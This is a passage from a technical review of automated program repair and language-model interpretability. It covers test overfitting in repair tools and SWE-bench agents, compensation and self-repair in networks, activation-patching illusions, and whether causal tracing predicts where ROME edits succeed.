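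Few programs have the two thorough sets of tests that the method needs. Smith and colleagues used 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. For each program, the instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment's requirements. The researchers made the other set mostly by computer, so that together its tests ran every branch of a model solution. They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) with the instructor's tests and kept the generated tests to judge the resulting patches.

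GenProg found a passing patch for about 60 percent of the faulty versions it tried, and RSRepair for 57 percent. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests. Programs that had failed many tests tended to improve, but for programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

One student's function for finding the median of three numbers shows how this happens. It passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. GenProg used the generated tests and found a patch that passed all six. The patched function could return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. That is wrong for inputs such as 6, 2 and 8, whose median is 6. But the only generated test with a second number smaller than the first used 2, 0 and 1, where the third number is the median.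 The patch fixed the one instructor's test that the student had failed and broke two that the student had passed.

Tests that covered more of the assignment led to better patches, but the source of the tests mattered too. Patches that the tools built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones, even though the generated tests ran every branch of the model solution. A test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault.

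Two other ideas helped little. GenProg can trim its patches to the smallest change that still passes, since a smaller change should be less likely to fit only the tests. Trimming had no measurable effect on overfitting. Smith and colleagues also combined several patches for the same bug and took the majority answer for each input. This improved results slightly at best, because the patches tended to be wrong in the same ways.

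The students overfitted as well. On the held-out tests, their final versions were not reliably better or worse than the tools' patches, even though the students could read the assignment. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers. But it suggests that people, like search programs, can overfit to a limited set of tests.

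### What automatically generated tests can add

Weak tests can let wrong patches through, and it is hard to fix this by generating more tests automatically. A program can easily produce thousands of inputs, but each test also needs the right answer, which is much harder to generate. Software researchers call this the oracle problem.

Test generators often run the current program and record whatever it returns as the expected answer. For the banking function, a generator might try to withdraw 500 from a balance of 100 and record −1. This is a good test, because it rules out the patch that deletes the check. But the generator might also try to withdraw 80 from a balance of 80 and record −1. A correct patch would fail that test, because −1 is the faulty result that the tool is supposed to repair.

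Yu and colleagues designed a method to filter out bad generated tests. It adds the tests one at a time and runs Nopol after each to find a new patch. If Nopol can't find a patch that satisfies the new test and those already accepted, the method drops the new test, assuming it probably contradicts the developers' own tests. It also drops any test that slows the search too much.

The method reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them and removed them completely in six. It barely helped with incomplete fixes, improving two of the 13 and making two worse. It kept both of Nopol's correct patches correct and turned at least one wrong patch into a correct one.

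The difference comes from how the tests were made. Generated tests use the old program's output as a guide to what the new program should do, so they can protect behaviour that was already correct. They can't provide the right answer where the old program was wrong, however many inputs are generated. That answer has to come from the developers' tests, a written specification or a person.

### Passing patches from coding agents

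GenProg ran the acceptance tests thousands of times and kept whatever passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent reads a description of the problem and writes its patch without seeing the tests used to grade it, so it can't fit the patch to them directly. The patch can still be wrong in a way those tests miss.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines the 877 passing patches of three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands). SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed at least one test that the developers' patch passed.

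The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find the remaining errors. It shows a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and asks it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6 percent of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so the researchers read a sample of 77 such patches. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issues didn't specify what the program should do where the patches differed.

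From this sample they estimated that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had raised the agents' reported success rates by a little over six percentage points. They counted none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be higher. Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions, and six were incomplete fixes.

One of the regressions closely resembles the deleted check in libtiff. The mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. SymPy's developers kept the check and corrected how it recognised imaginary numbers.

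*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method on newer agents. It took 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model first wrote tests for code that was related to the developers' patch but that existing tests did not run. The model then wrote deliberately wrong versions of that patch, kept those that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them.

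The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its success rate fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Across the 30 agents, success rates fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. On a sample of 150 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the average fall was 16.5 points, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developers' patch converted the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail if the password were a number. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

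The estimates of 11 and 20 percent are hard to compare because they concern different agents and the two groups treated unclear requirements differently. Wang and colleagues left a patch undecided when the issue didn't specify the required behavior, while *SWE-ABS* rejected any patch that failed its strengthened tests. Both groups found a far smaller share of wrong patches than Qi and colleagues, who found that nearly all of GenProg's patches were wrong.

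Experiments on whether fault locations help agents write repairs use the same benchmark and usually count passing patches. The pass rates with and without a location often differ by only a few percentage points, which is less than the share of passing patches that may be wrong. The comparison still holds if wrong patches are equally common in both conditions, but we can't tell that from the pass rates alone.

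### Tests that reject correct patches

Making tests stricter creates the opposite error. A test can check for something that the developers' patch happens to do but the task doesn't require, such as a particular wording for an error message. It then rejects other patches that are just as good.

SWE-bench Verified exists because of this problem. The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, and some of their tests were too specific or had nothing to do with the issue. OpenAI hired 93 developers to find such tasks, and their review produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* had the same problem with its own new tests. After a language model had tried to remove requirements specific to the developers' patch, the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and still found such requirements in 53. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers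 the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or about 15 percent of the total.

Both errors matter to an agent that writes its own tests while it works, because it stops at a wrong patch if its tests are too weak and throws away a correct one if they are too strict. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents avoid both errors. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and used the official tests to sort them into 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong ones. Twelve agents then wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran those tests on all the patches.

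Neither rate in this table means much without the other, because a test suite that rejects every patch would catch all the wrong ones. The last column gives the share of tasks for which the agent's tests failed on the original program, passed with the developers' patch and classified every collected patch correctly.

| Model behind the agent | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
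|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol was the best at catching wrong patches, but its tests also rejected about half of the correct ones. Its lead in the last column over Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 was too small to be statistically reliable. That column sets a very high standard, because tasks averaged about 133 patches each and a single wrong verdict failed the task. The researchers had also removed tasks that agents found easy. The agents' tests may therefore be useful despite the low scores, but an agent can't safely rely on its own tests alone to judge a patch.

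The usual check for a new test is that it fails on the faulty program and passes once the developers' fix is applied. GPT-5.6-sol's tests met this standard on 59.3 percent of the tasks, far more often than they judged every patch correctly. One test that met it was for a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when its settings listed several default network addresses. The test didn't check the order of the addresses, although the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a correct patch. It accepted 49.1 percent of the correct patches for that task and rejected 66.2 percent of the wrong ones.

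The issue did not mention the order of the addresses either, so calling the first patch wrong depends on trusting the official tests. The whole study relies on official tests in this way, because it counts a patch as correct if it passes them. Lu and colleagues tried to exclude tasks with weak or overly specific tests, but some of their "correct" patches may still be wrong.

They also found that training a model to write better tests can improve its repairs. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, solved 67.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified on average after training on examples of repairs. Adding examples of test writing whose tests met the usual standard raised this to 69.5 percent. Choosing examples whose tests could tell right patches from wrong ones raised it to 70.2 percent with the same amount of data, and to 71.8 percent with twice as much. The researchers did not test whether the small difference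 between the two ways of choosing examples was reliable, and these scores again count patches that pass the official tests.

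## Why a correct location can be the wrong place to intervene

Many of Kali's wrong patches changed exactly the right line of a program. Language models add a further difficulty, because the part involved in a failure may not be the part to change. Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "located" for three different findings. A probe can show that information is readable at some place in the network. An ablation or an activation patch can show that disturbing that place changes the answer. An edit can show that changing the weights there changes the behaviour without too much damage. None of these findings implies the others, and a repair requires the third.

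Five things can separate a part that carries a failure from a part whose change repairs it:

- Other parts push toward the same wrong answer, or later layers make up for the part that a researcher removes.
- Something elsewhere in the network cancels or outweighs the change.
- The part also helps to produce correct answers, which the change damages.
- The part holds readable information that the rest of the network doesn't use.
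- The failure is an omission, so the part holds nothing correct to restore.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores a wrong answer 4.5 logits above the right one, and five layers account for the whole lead, contributing 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Direct logit attribution would correctly identify the first layer as the largest contributor. But removing that layer leaves a lead of 3.3, so the model still gives the wrong answer. Removing the three largest contributors leaves 1.4. Even removing all five only produces a tie, because no part of this network raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's.

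Now suppose a researcher subtracts 5 from the lead at some other layer, which had no part in the error. The lead becomes −0.5 and the model answers correctly. The edit works because it is large enough, so its success isn't evidence of where the error came from.

Later layers may also compensate for an intervention. If they restore 70 percent of whatever it removes, removing the first layer reduces the wrong answer's lead by only 0.36 logits, to 4.14. If the researcher subtracted 5 logits early in the network, the lead would shrink by only 1.5, to 3.0. Subtracting 5 after the last layer avoids the problem because no later layer can compensate.

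The model also has to keep its correct answers. On a second input, where the same token is right, the same five layers add 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for a lead of 4.0. The table shows the token's lead on both inputs.

| Change | Input where the token is wrong | Input where the token is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 (error) | 4.0 (correct) |
| Remove the first layer | 3.3 (error) | 2.9 (correct) |
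| Remove the first layer, later layers restore 70% | 4.14 (error) | 3.67 (correct) |
| Remove all five layers | 0 (tie) | 0 (tie) |
| Subtract 5 after the last layer | −0.5 (correct) | −1.0 (error) |

A fixed subtraction must exceed 4.5 to repair the first input, but anything above 4.0 breaks the second. A repair that works for both has to depend on something that differs between them. The list of contributions doesn't show what that is, because it is almost the same for both inputs.

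### Later layers that make up for a removal

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give the best-known evidence of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player is known for. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, because the replacement also disturbs every later layer that uses this layer's output.

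Two effects explained the difference. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logits.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text by removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct next token but removing it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, the network has "self-repaired" the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a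 head even raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this self-repair happened without any later layer responding to the removal. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number leaves everything else in it slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect accounted for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. They thought self-repair was too noisy to have one clear explanation.

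Later work has questioned whether the rest of the network reacts to damage at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that an ablation compares only two states, with the part and without it, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a part that always responds in proportion to its input. The researchers therefore changed the signal gradually in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons from their normal activation (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to the activation for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much 81 directions later in the network, mostly single neurons, supported the correct verdict.

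A backup that switches on would show no change at first and then a jump. Most of the measurements instead fell close to a straight line:

support(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's support when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly that support depends on the signal. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those. If, for example, own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the direction's support in the intact model is −1.0, so it opposes the correct verdict. Neutralising the signal raises its support to +0.5. An ablation study would record this 1.5-logit increase as a backup switching on, although the direction followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such directions counterweights.

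The lines also predicted measurements at intermediate values of λ that the researchers had not used to fit them. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the main task had one-word answers and the researchers chose directions whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. In a smaller check on a different task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

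How much a network makes up for a removal also depends on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". They removed attention heads that favoured "Mary" in six models of the Pythia family, and split the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

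harm at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − net backup − effect of rescaling

"Suppression" means that some heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When less of the network raises the score of "Mary", these heads lower it less.

When 0.5 logits were removed, the smallest model (410 million parameters) restored about 0.55, leaving its preference for "Mary" slightly stronger than before. In the largest (12 billion), the preference remained 0.38 logits weaker. The suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression to release. It still had some protection, since preventing selected backup heads from adjusting weakened the preference by another 0.30 logits in a separate test that removed about 0.85.

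A repair that fails in a small model because of compensation might therefore work better in a larger one, though this evidence covers only one kind of sentence. All these experiments weakened correct answers or verdicts. Heads that suppress whatever the model is about to predict would probably also reduce the effect of removing support for a wrong answer, but that hasn't been tested.

Compensation also makes the relevant parts harder to find. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of removing them, then scores how well the ranking separates backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.60. First removing the three main heads that the backups stand in for raised the score to 0.94. Someone who deletes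 only the parts found through single ablations is likely to leave the backups in place.

### Changes that the next layer cancels

Layers can also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

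An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B tested whether one layer's output caused the next layer's response by changing the strength of that output. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it made the next layer oppose it less, roughly in proportion. But among the strongest components of a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Two changes of the same size at the same layer can therefore have very different effects. Adding one unit could leave almost nothing after the next layer or about 1.5 units, depending on the direction.

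Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs a very strong push, since the opposition begins to weaken once a layer's output is more than doubled. They didn't test that explanation in a steering experiment. Counterweights could also hinder a repair that strengthens a correct signal, because their opposition would grow with the signal if the straight-line rule continues beyond the normal activation.

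### Parts that also produce correct answers

A model's correct answers can depend heavily on a few neurons. Ahmad and colleagues took the two neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict and replaced their activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite verdict. In Gemma-2-9B, this cut the combined lead of the correct verdicts on a true and a false statement from 9.50 to 4.38 logits. The experiment used only statements that the model had judged correctly. If a researcher traced a wrong verdict to the same two neurons, the location could be correct, but turning them down would also weaken many correct verdicts.

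A part can also look faulty when it is doing something useful. The suppressing heads in the smallest Pythia model push against "Mary", the right answer, by about a quarter of its final lead, so a search for parts that oppose the correct answer would find them. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller models, the preference for the right name rose above its final level partway through the network and then fell. They suggest that the suppressing heads developed to correct this excess. The excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. If they are right, switching off these heads would make the model more confident on these sentences but remove a correction that it may need elsewhere.

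### Failures with nothing to restore

In the worked example, removing all five layers led to a tie because no part of the network pushed the output towards the right answer. Real failures can have the same problem when the model never learned what it needed. Causal tracing can restore "Seattle" because the model had already learned where the Space Needle was, so a clean run contains activations that lead to the right answer.

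No such run exists for a rule the model has never learned. This was true for some of the outdated code that Gu and colleagues studied, because a model trained before a software library changed can't have learned the new rule. Localization can show which neurons produce the old code, but someone has to supply the new code, as with a software bug whose fix only adds lines.

A successful patching experiment can hide something the model is missing. Suppose a model gets one determinant right and another wrong, and copying an activation from the first run into the second corrects a sign error. This shows that the activation can affect the sign, but it doesn't give the model a way to produce that activation by itself on the next matrix.

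### Readable information and the patching illusion

Probes can find information that a model doesn't use. In Zavattari and colleagues' models, for example, they found an unused signal that a request was clear. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that unused information can also make activation patching misleading, even though patching changes the model. This happens when researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, which they often find by searching for the direction whose replacement changes the answer most effectively.

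Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but it has no effect on later computation. The second is 0 on both prompts, but raising it to 1 would change the network's answer. Copying the whole activation from A into the run on B gives (2, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. Copying only the part that lies along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise equally, gives (1, 1). The answer now changes because the second number is 1, even though that number was 0 on both prompts and carried no information about either.

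The diagonal combines a direction that differs between the prompts but has no effect with one that has an effect but doesn't normally differ. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "disconnected" and the second "dormant". Many such combinations are possible in a transformer's MLP blocks, because their output matrix maps many directions in their internal activations to zero.

They found a real case in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer made the layer appear to store the order of the names, although earlier work had found that it contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of whether the model used it, so their criticism doesn't apply to every patch along a direction. The same mathematics links these patches to small weight edits, which may explain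 why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that editing a fact can succeed in weights where the fact doesn't appear to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. The test removes whatever part of a direction the next matrix ignores, then checks whether patching along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. The network copies its input x through three internal numbers:

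internal values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third number carries the input to the output, and both groups considered it a proper location. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the third number from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. But after the test removes the ignored part of that direction, the patch raises the output only to 1.8. The patch then has only one-fifth of its original effect, so the test would reject the correct location.

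According to Wu and colleagues, this happens because real activations often vary along directions that the next matrix ignores. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The directions in MLP layers changed the name as expected in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while the model solved 91.6 percent of the sentences. They took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch moved the logits toward the other name, and that shift can be large even when the top answer doesn't change.

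The two sides later moved closer. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* limits its warning to "naïve approaches", and Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, had by then joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author. The remaining disagreement matters more for explaining a model than for repairing one. A patch through a dormant direction changes the output, so it may be usable as a repair even though it isn't good evidence that the model normally computes its answer there.

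### Testing a location by editing it

Researchers often support a proposed location by editing the model there and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strongly a successful edit supports the proposed location. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with common misconceptions.

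They began by repeating an earlier steering experiment. They trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each selected head with the usual vector, the difference between its average activations on truthful and false answers. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the scores, since a model could be perfectly truthful by never saying anything useful.

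Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence than a matched control usually provides, because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. In a head where truthful and false answers were hard to tell apart, the steering vector would be mostly noise. The random heads might have failed because the method produced poor vectors for them, even if better ones existed.

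#### Finding the best intervention at a chosen head

A fair comparison needs the best intervention available at each place. Wang and Veitch searched for it by fine-tuning on pairs of truthful and false answers to the same question. For each pair, they calculated how much more the truthful answer had gained than the false one:

gain = log[π(truthful)/π₀(truthful)] − log[π(false)/π₀(false)]

Here π is the probability under the changed model and π₀ the probability under the original. The training method, called IPO, minimises

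(gain − 1/(2τ))²

The setting τ determines the target gain. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which makes the truthful answer about 148 times more likely relative to the false one. The penalty grows as the gain moves away from the target in either direction, so training doesn't reward raising the gain indefinitely to the detriment of everything else.

They then had to confine the change to particular heads. Each attention layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads into one long vector o and multiplies it by a matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. An ordinary LoRA of the smallest size would add (a · o)b to the stream, where a and b are learned vectors. By that point the matrix has mixed the heads together, so no part of b belongs to any one head. Wang and Veitch instead used

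change to the residual stream = (a · o) × Wb

Since b now comes before the matrix, it has a separate section for each head. Setting a section to zero prevents the intervention from writing through that head. For each remaining head, the change is the same as adding a vector to the head's output, scaled by a · o, which depends on the input. Finding a good steering intervention thus becomes a standard fine-tuning problem.

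#### Selected heads and random heads

When the trained intervention could act on any head, it made answers far more truthful than the original steering method had, while barely reducing their informativeness. Restricting it to the 16 selected heads gave nearly the same result. Taken alone, this result would look like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

Wang and Veitch then trained interventions for the same random sets of heads that had done badly before. Many now did as well as the selected heads, whose earlier advantage had come largely from the steering method.

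Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they repeated the experiment with one head at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, editing any one of five was as effective as the unrestricted intervention, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Since editing any one of several unrelated heads gave nearly the best result available, none of them could be *the* location of truthfulness.

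The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of asking the model to write its own. The probes may therefore have found something real about how the model rates answers it is shown, but they were little help in choosing where to intervene to change what it writes.

The interventions are less local than they seem, because the restriction applies only to b, which determines where the change is written. The strength of the change, a · o, can still depend on every head in the same layer, so an intervention on a random head may have used information from other heads. The experiment shows that many heads can deliver the change, but it is weaker evidence that each of them contains all the information the change depends on.

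It also covers one model and one broad behaviour. A model can become more truthful in many ways, but there might be fewer places to fix a narrow fault such as a wrong sign. Location still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the unrestricted result.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is, by itself, little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Comparing it with an edit at a random place doesn't solve the problem if the editing method suits the selected place better. A fair test requires searching equally hard for a good edit at both places. The result is more encouraging for someone who only wants a repair, because edits may work in many places. The choice among them then depends on what else each edit affects, which this experiment checked mainly by measuring whether the answers stayed informative.

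## Editing stored facts: where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Much of the evidence on whether locating something in a model helps to change it comes from single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. A short prompt can test each fact, which makes it convenient to compare where a model seems to recall the fact with where an edit changes it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME, an editing method based on the results of causal tracing.

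### Tracing a fact through the network

Causal tracing adds noise to a fact's subject and tests which activations bring the answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but noise on "The Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The tracing effect measures how far that probability rises again when the researcher restores the activation at one token position and one layer:

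tracing effect = p(true answer, noised subject, activation restored) − p(true answer, noised subject)

If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401, its tracing effect would be 0.4. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together when tracing MLP or attention blocks, because a single block contributes little.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the name's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token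 of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats an MLP block as a memory that returns a value when given a key. One weight matrix in the block produces the neurons' activations, and a second, W, holds their write vectors. ROME takes the list of activations as the key k and the block's output as the value v, so that

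Wk = v

For the Space Needle, the key identifies the subject and the value carries the information the model retrieves about it. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME edits W in three steps so that the same key returns a different value.

1. **The key.** ROME runs short texts that end with "Space Needle" and records the neurons' activations at the last token of the name, in one chosen layer. It averages them over 50 random openings to get the key k\*.
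2. **The new value.** ROME searches for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties.
3. **The weight change.** ROME calculates the new matrix Ŵ directly:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the target value for ROME's edit and the value the block returns now. C is a matrix that records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, so multiplying it by a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The denominator is a single number that makes Ŵk\* equal exactly v\*. Of all the matrices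 that return v\* for this key, Ŵ changes the values for other keys the least, measured by squared error.

A small example shows what C does. Suppose an MLP has two neurons and outputs one number, with W = (2, 1) and k\* = (1, 1). The output is 3 and we want 8. Suppose also that the first neuron is active four times as often as the second in ordinary text, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ is 5/1.25 = 4. The change to W is (1, 4), which is larger for the less active neuron, and it gives Ŵ = (3, 5) and an output of 8.

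Most of the change goes to the neuron that other texts seldom use. The value for a different subject with the key (1, 0) would rise from 2 to 3. If ROME had ignored C and split the change equally, that value would have risen to 4.5.

ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in virtually every test on 7,500 deliberately false facts in GPT-2 XL. The new answer was also more likely on 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts, and the model's answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. For a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change.

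Both methods edit layers that had high average scores in tracing. To check that choice, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits generalized best to paraphrases around layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Tracing scores and successful edits

On average, tracing effects and editing success can peak in nearly the same layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT work well on GPT-J when they edit layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest traces in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

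If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better at a given layer for facts with strong traces there. Hase and colleagues measured success by how far an edit raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to overwrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

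They then combined results from layers throughout the model and calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information could explain.

| Information used | Variation in ROME's rewrite scores explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points.

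These figures need care because ROME's scores varied little. The average was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failure of edits there. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because the layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variation. Adding the tracing effect still raised this only to 30.3 percent.

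Hase and colleagues found much the same result in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so it doesn't depend on facts being spread across every layer.

### Four other editing problems

Causal tracing restores a true answer, while ROME inserts a false one, so we might not expect their results to agree. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems to make the two tasks more alike. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer and fine-tuning of five adjacent layers. The table uses their example, a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid that ends with "is located in". The last column gives the largest improvement among the four methods when the tracing effect is added to the layer as a predictor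 of edit success.

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Variation in rewrite scores that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
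| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

The Fact Erasure result is especially surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with deleting it. Only Fact Forcing showed even a modest link between where a fact is found and where it can be changed, and mainly with fine-tuning.

Hase and colleagues attribute that link to the noised subject. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of "Spain", but it leaves the subject intact, and tracing helped less. This is likely because Fact Forcing and causal tracing both restore information about the subject that the noise removed. With an intact subject, the model's normal recall continues, and the edit has to change the result. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since few people need a model to answer correctly when its input is noise. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle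 layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

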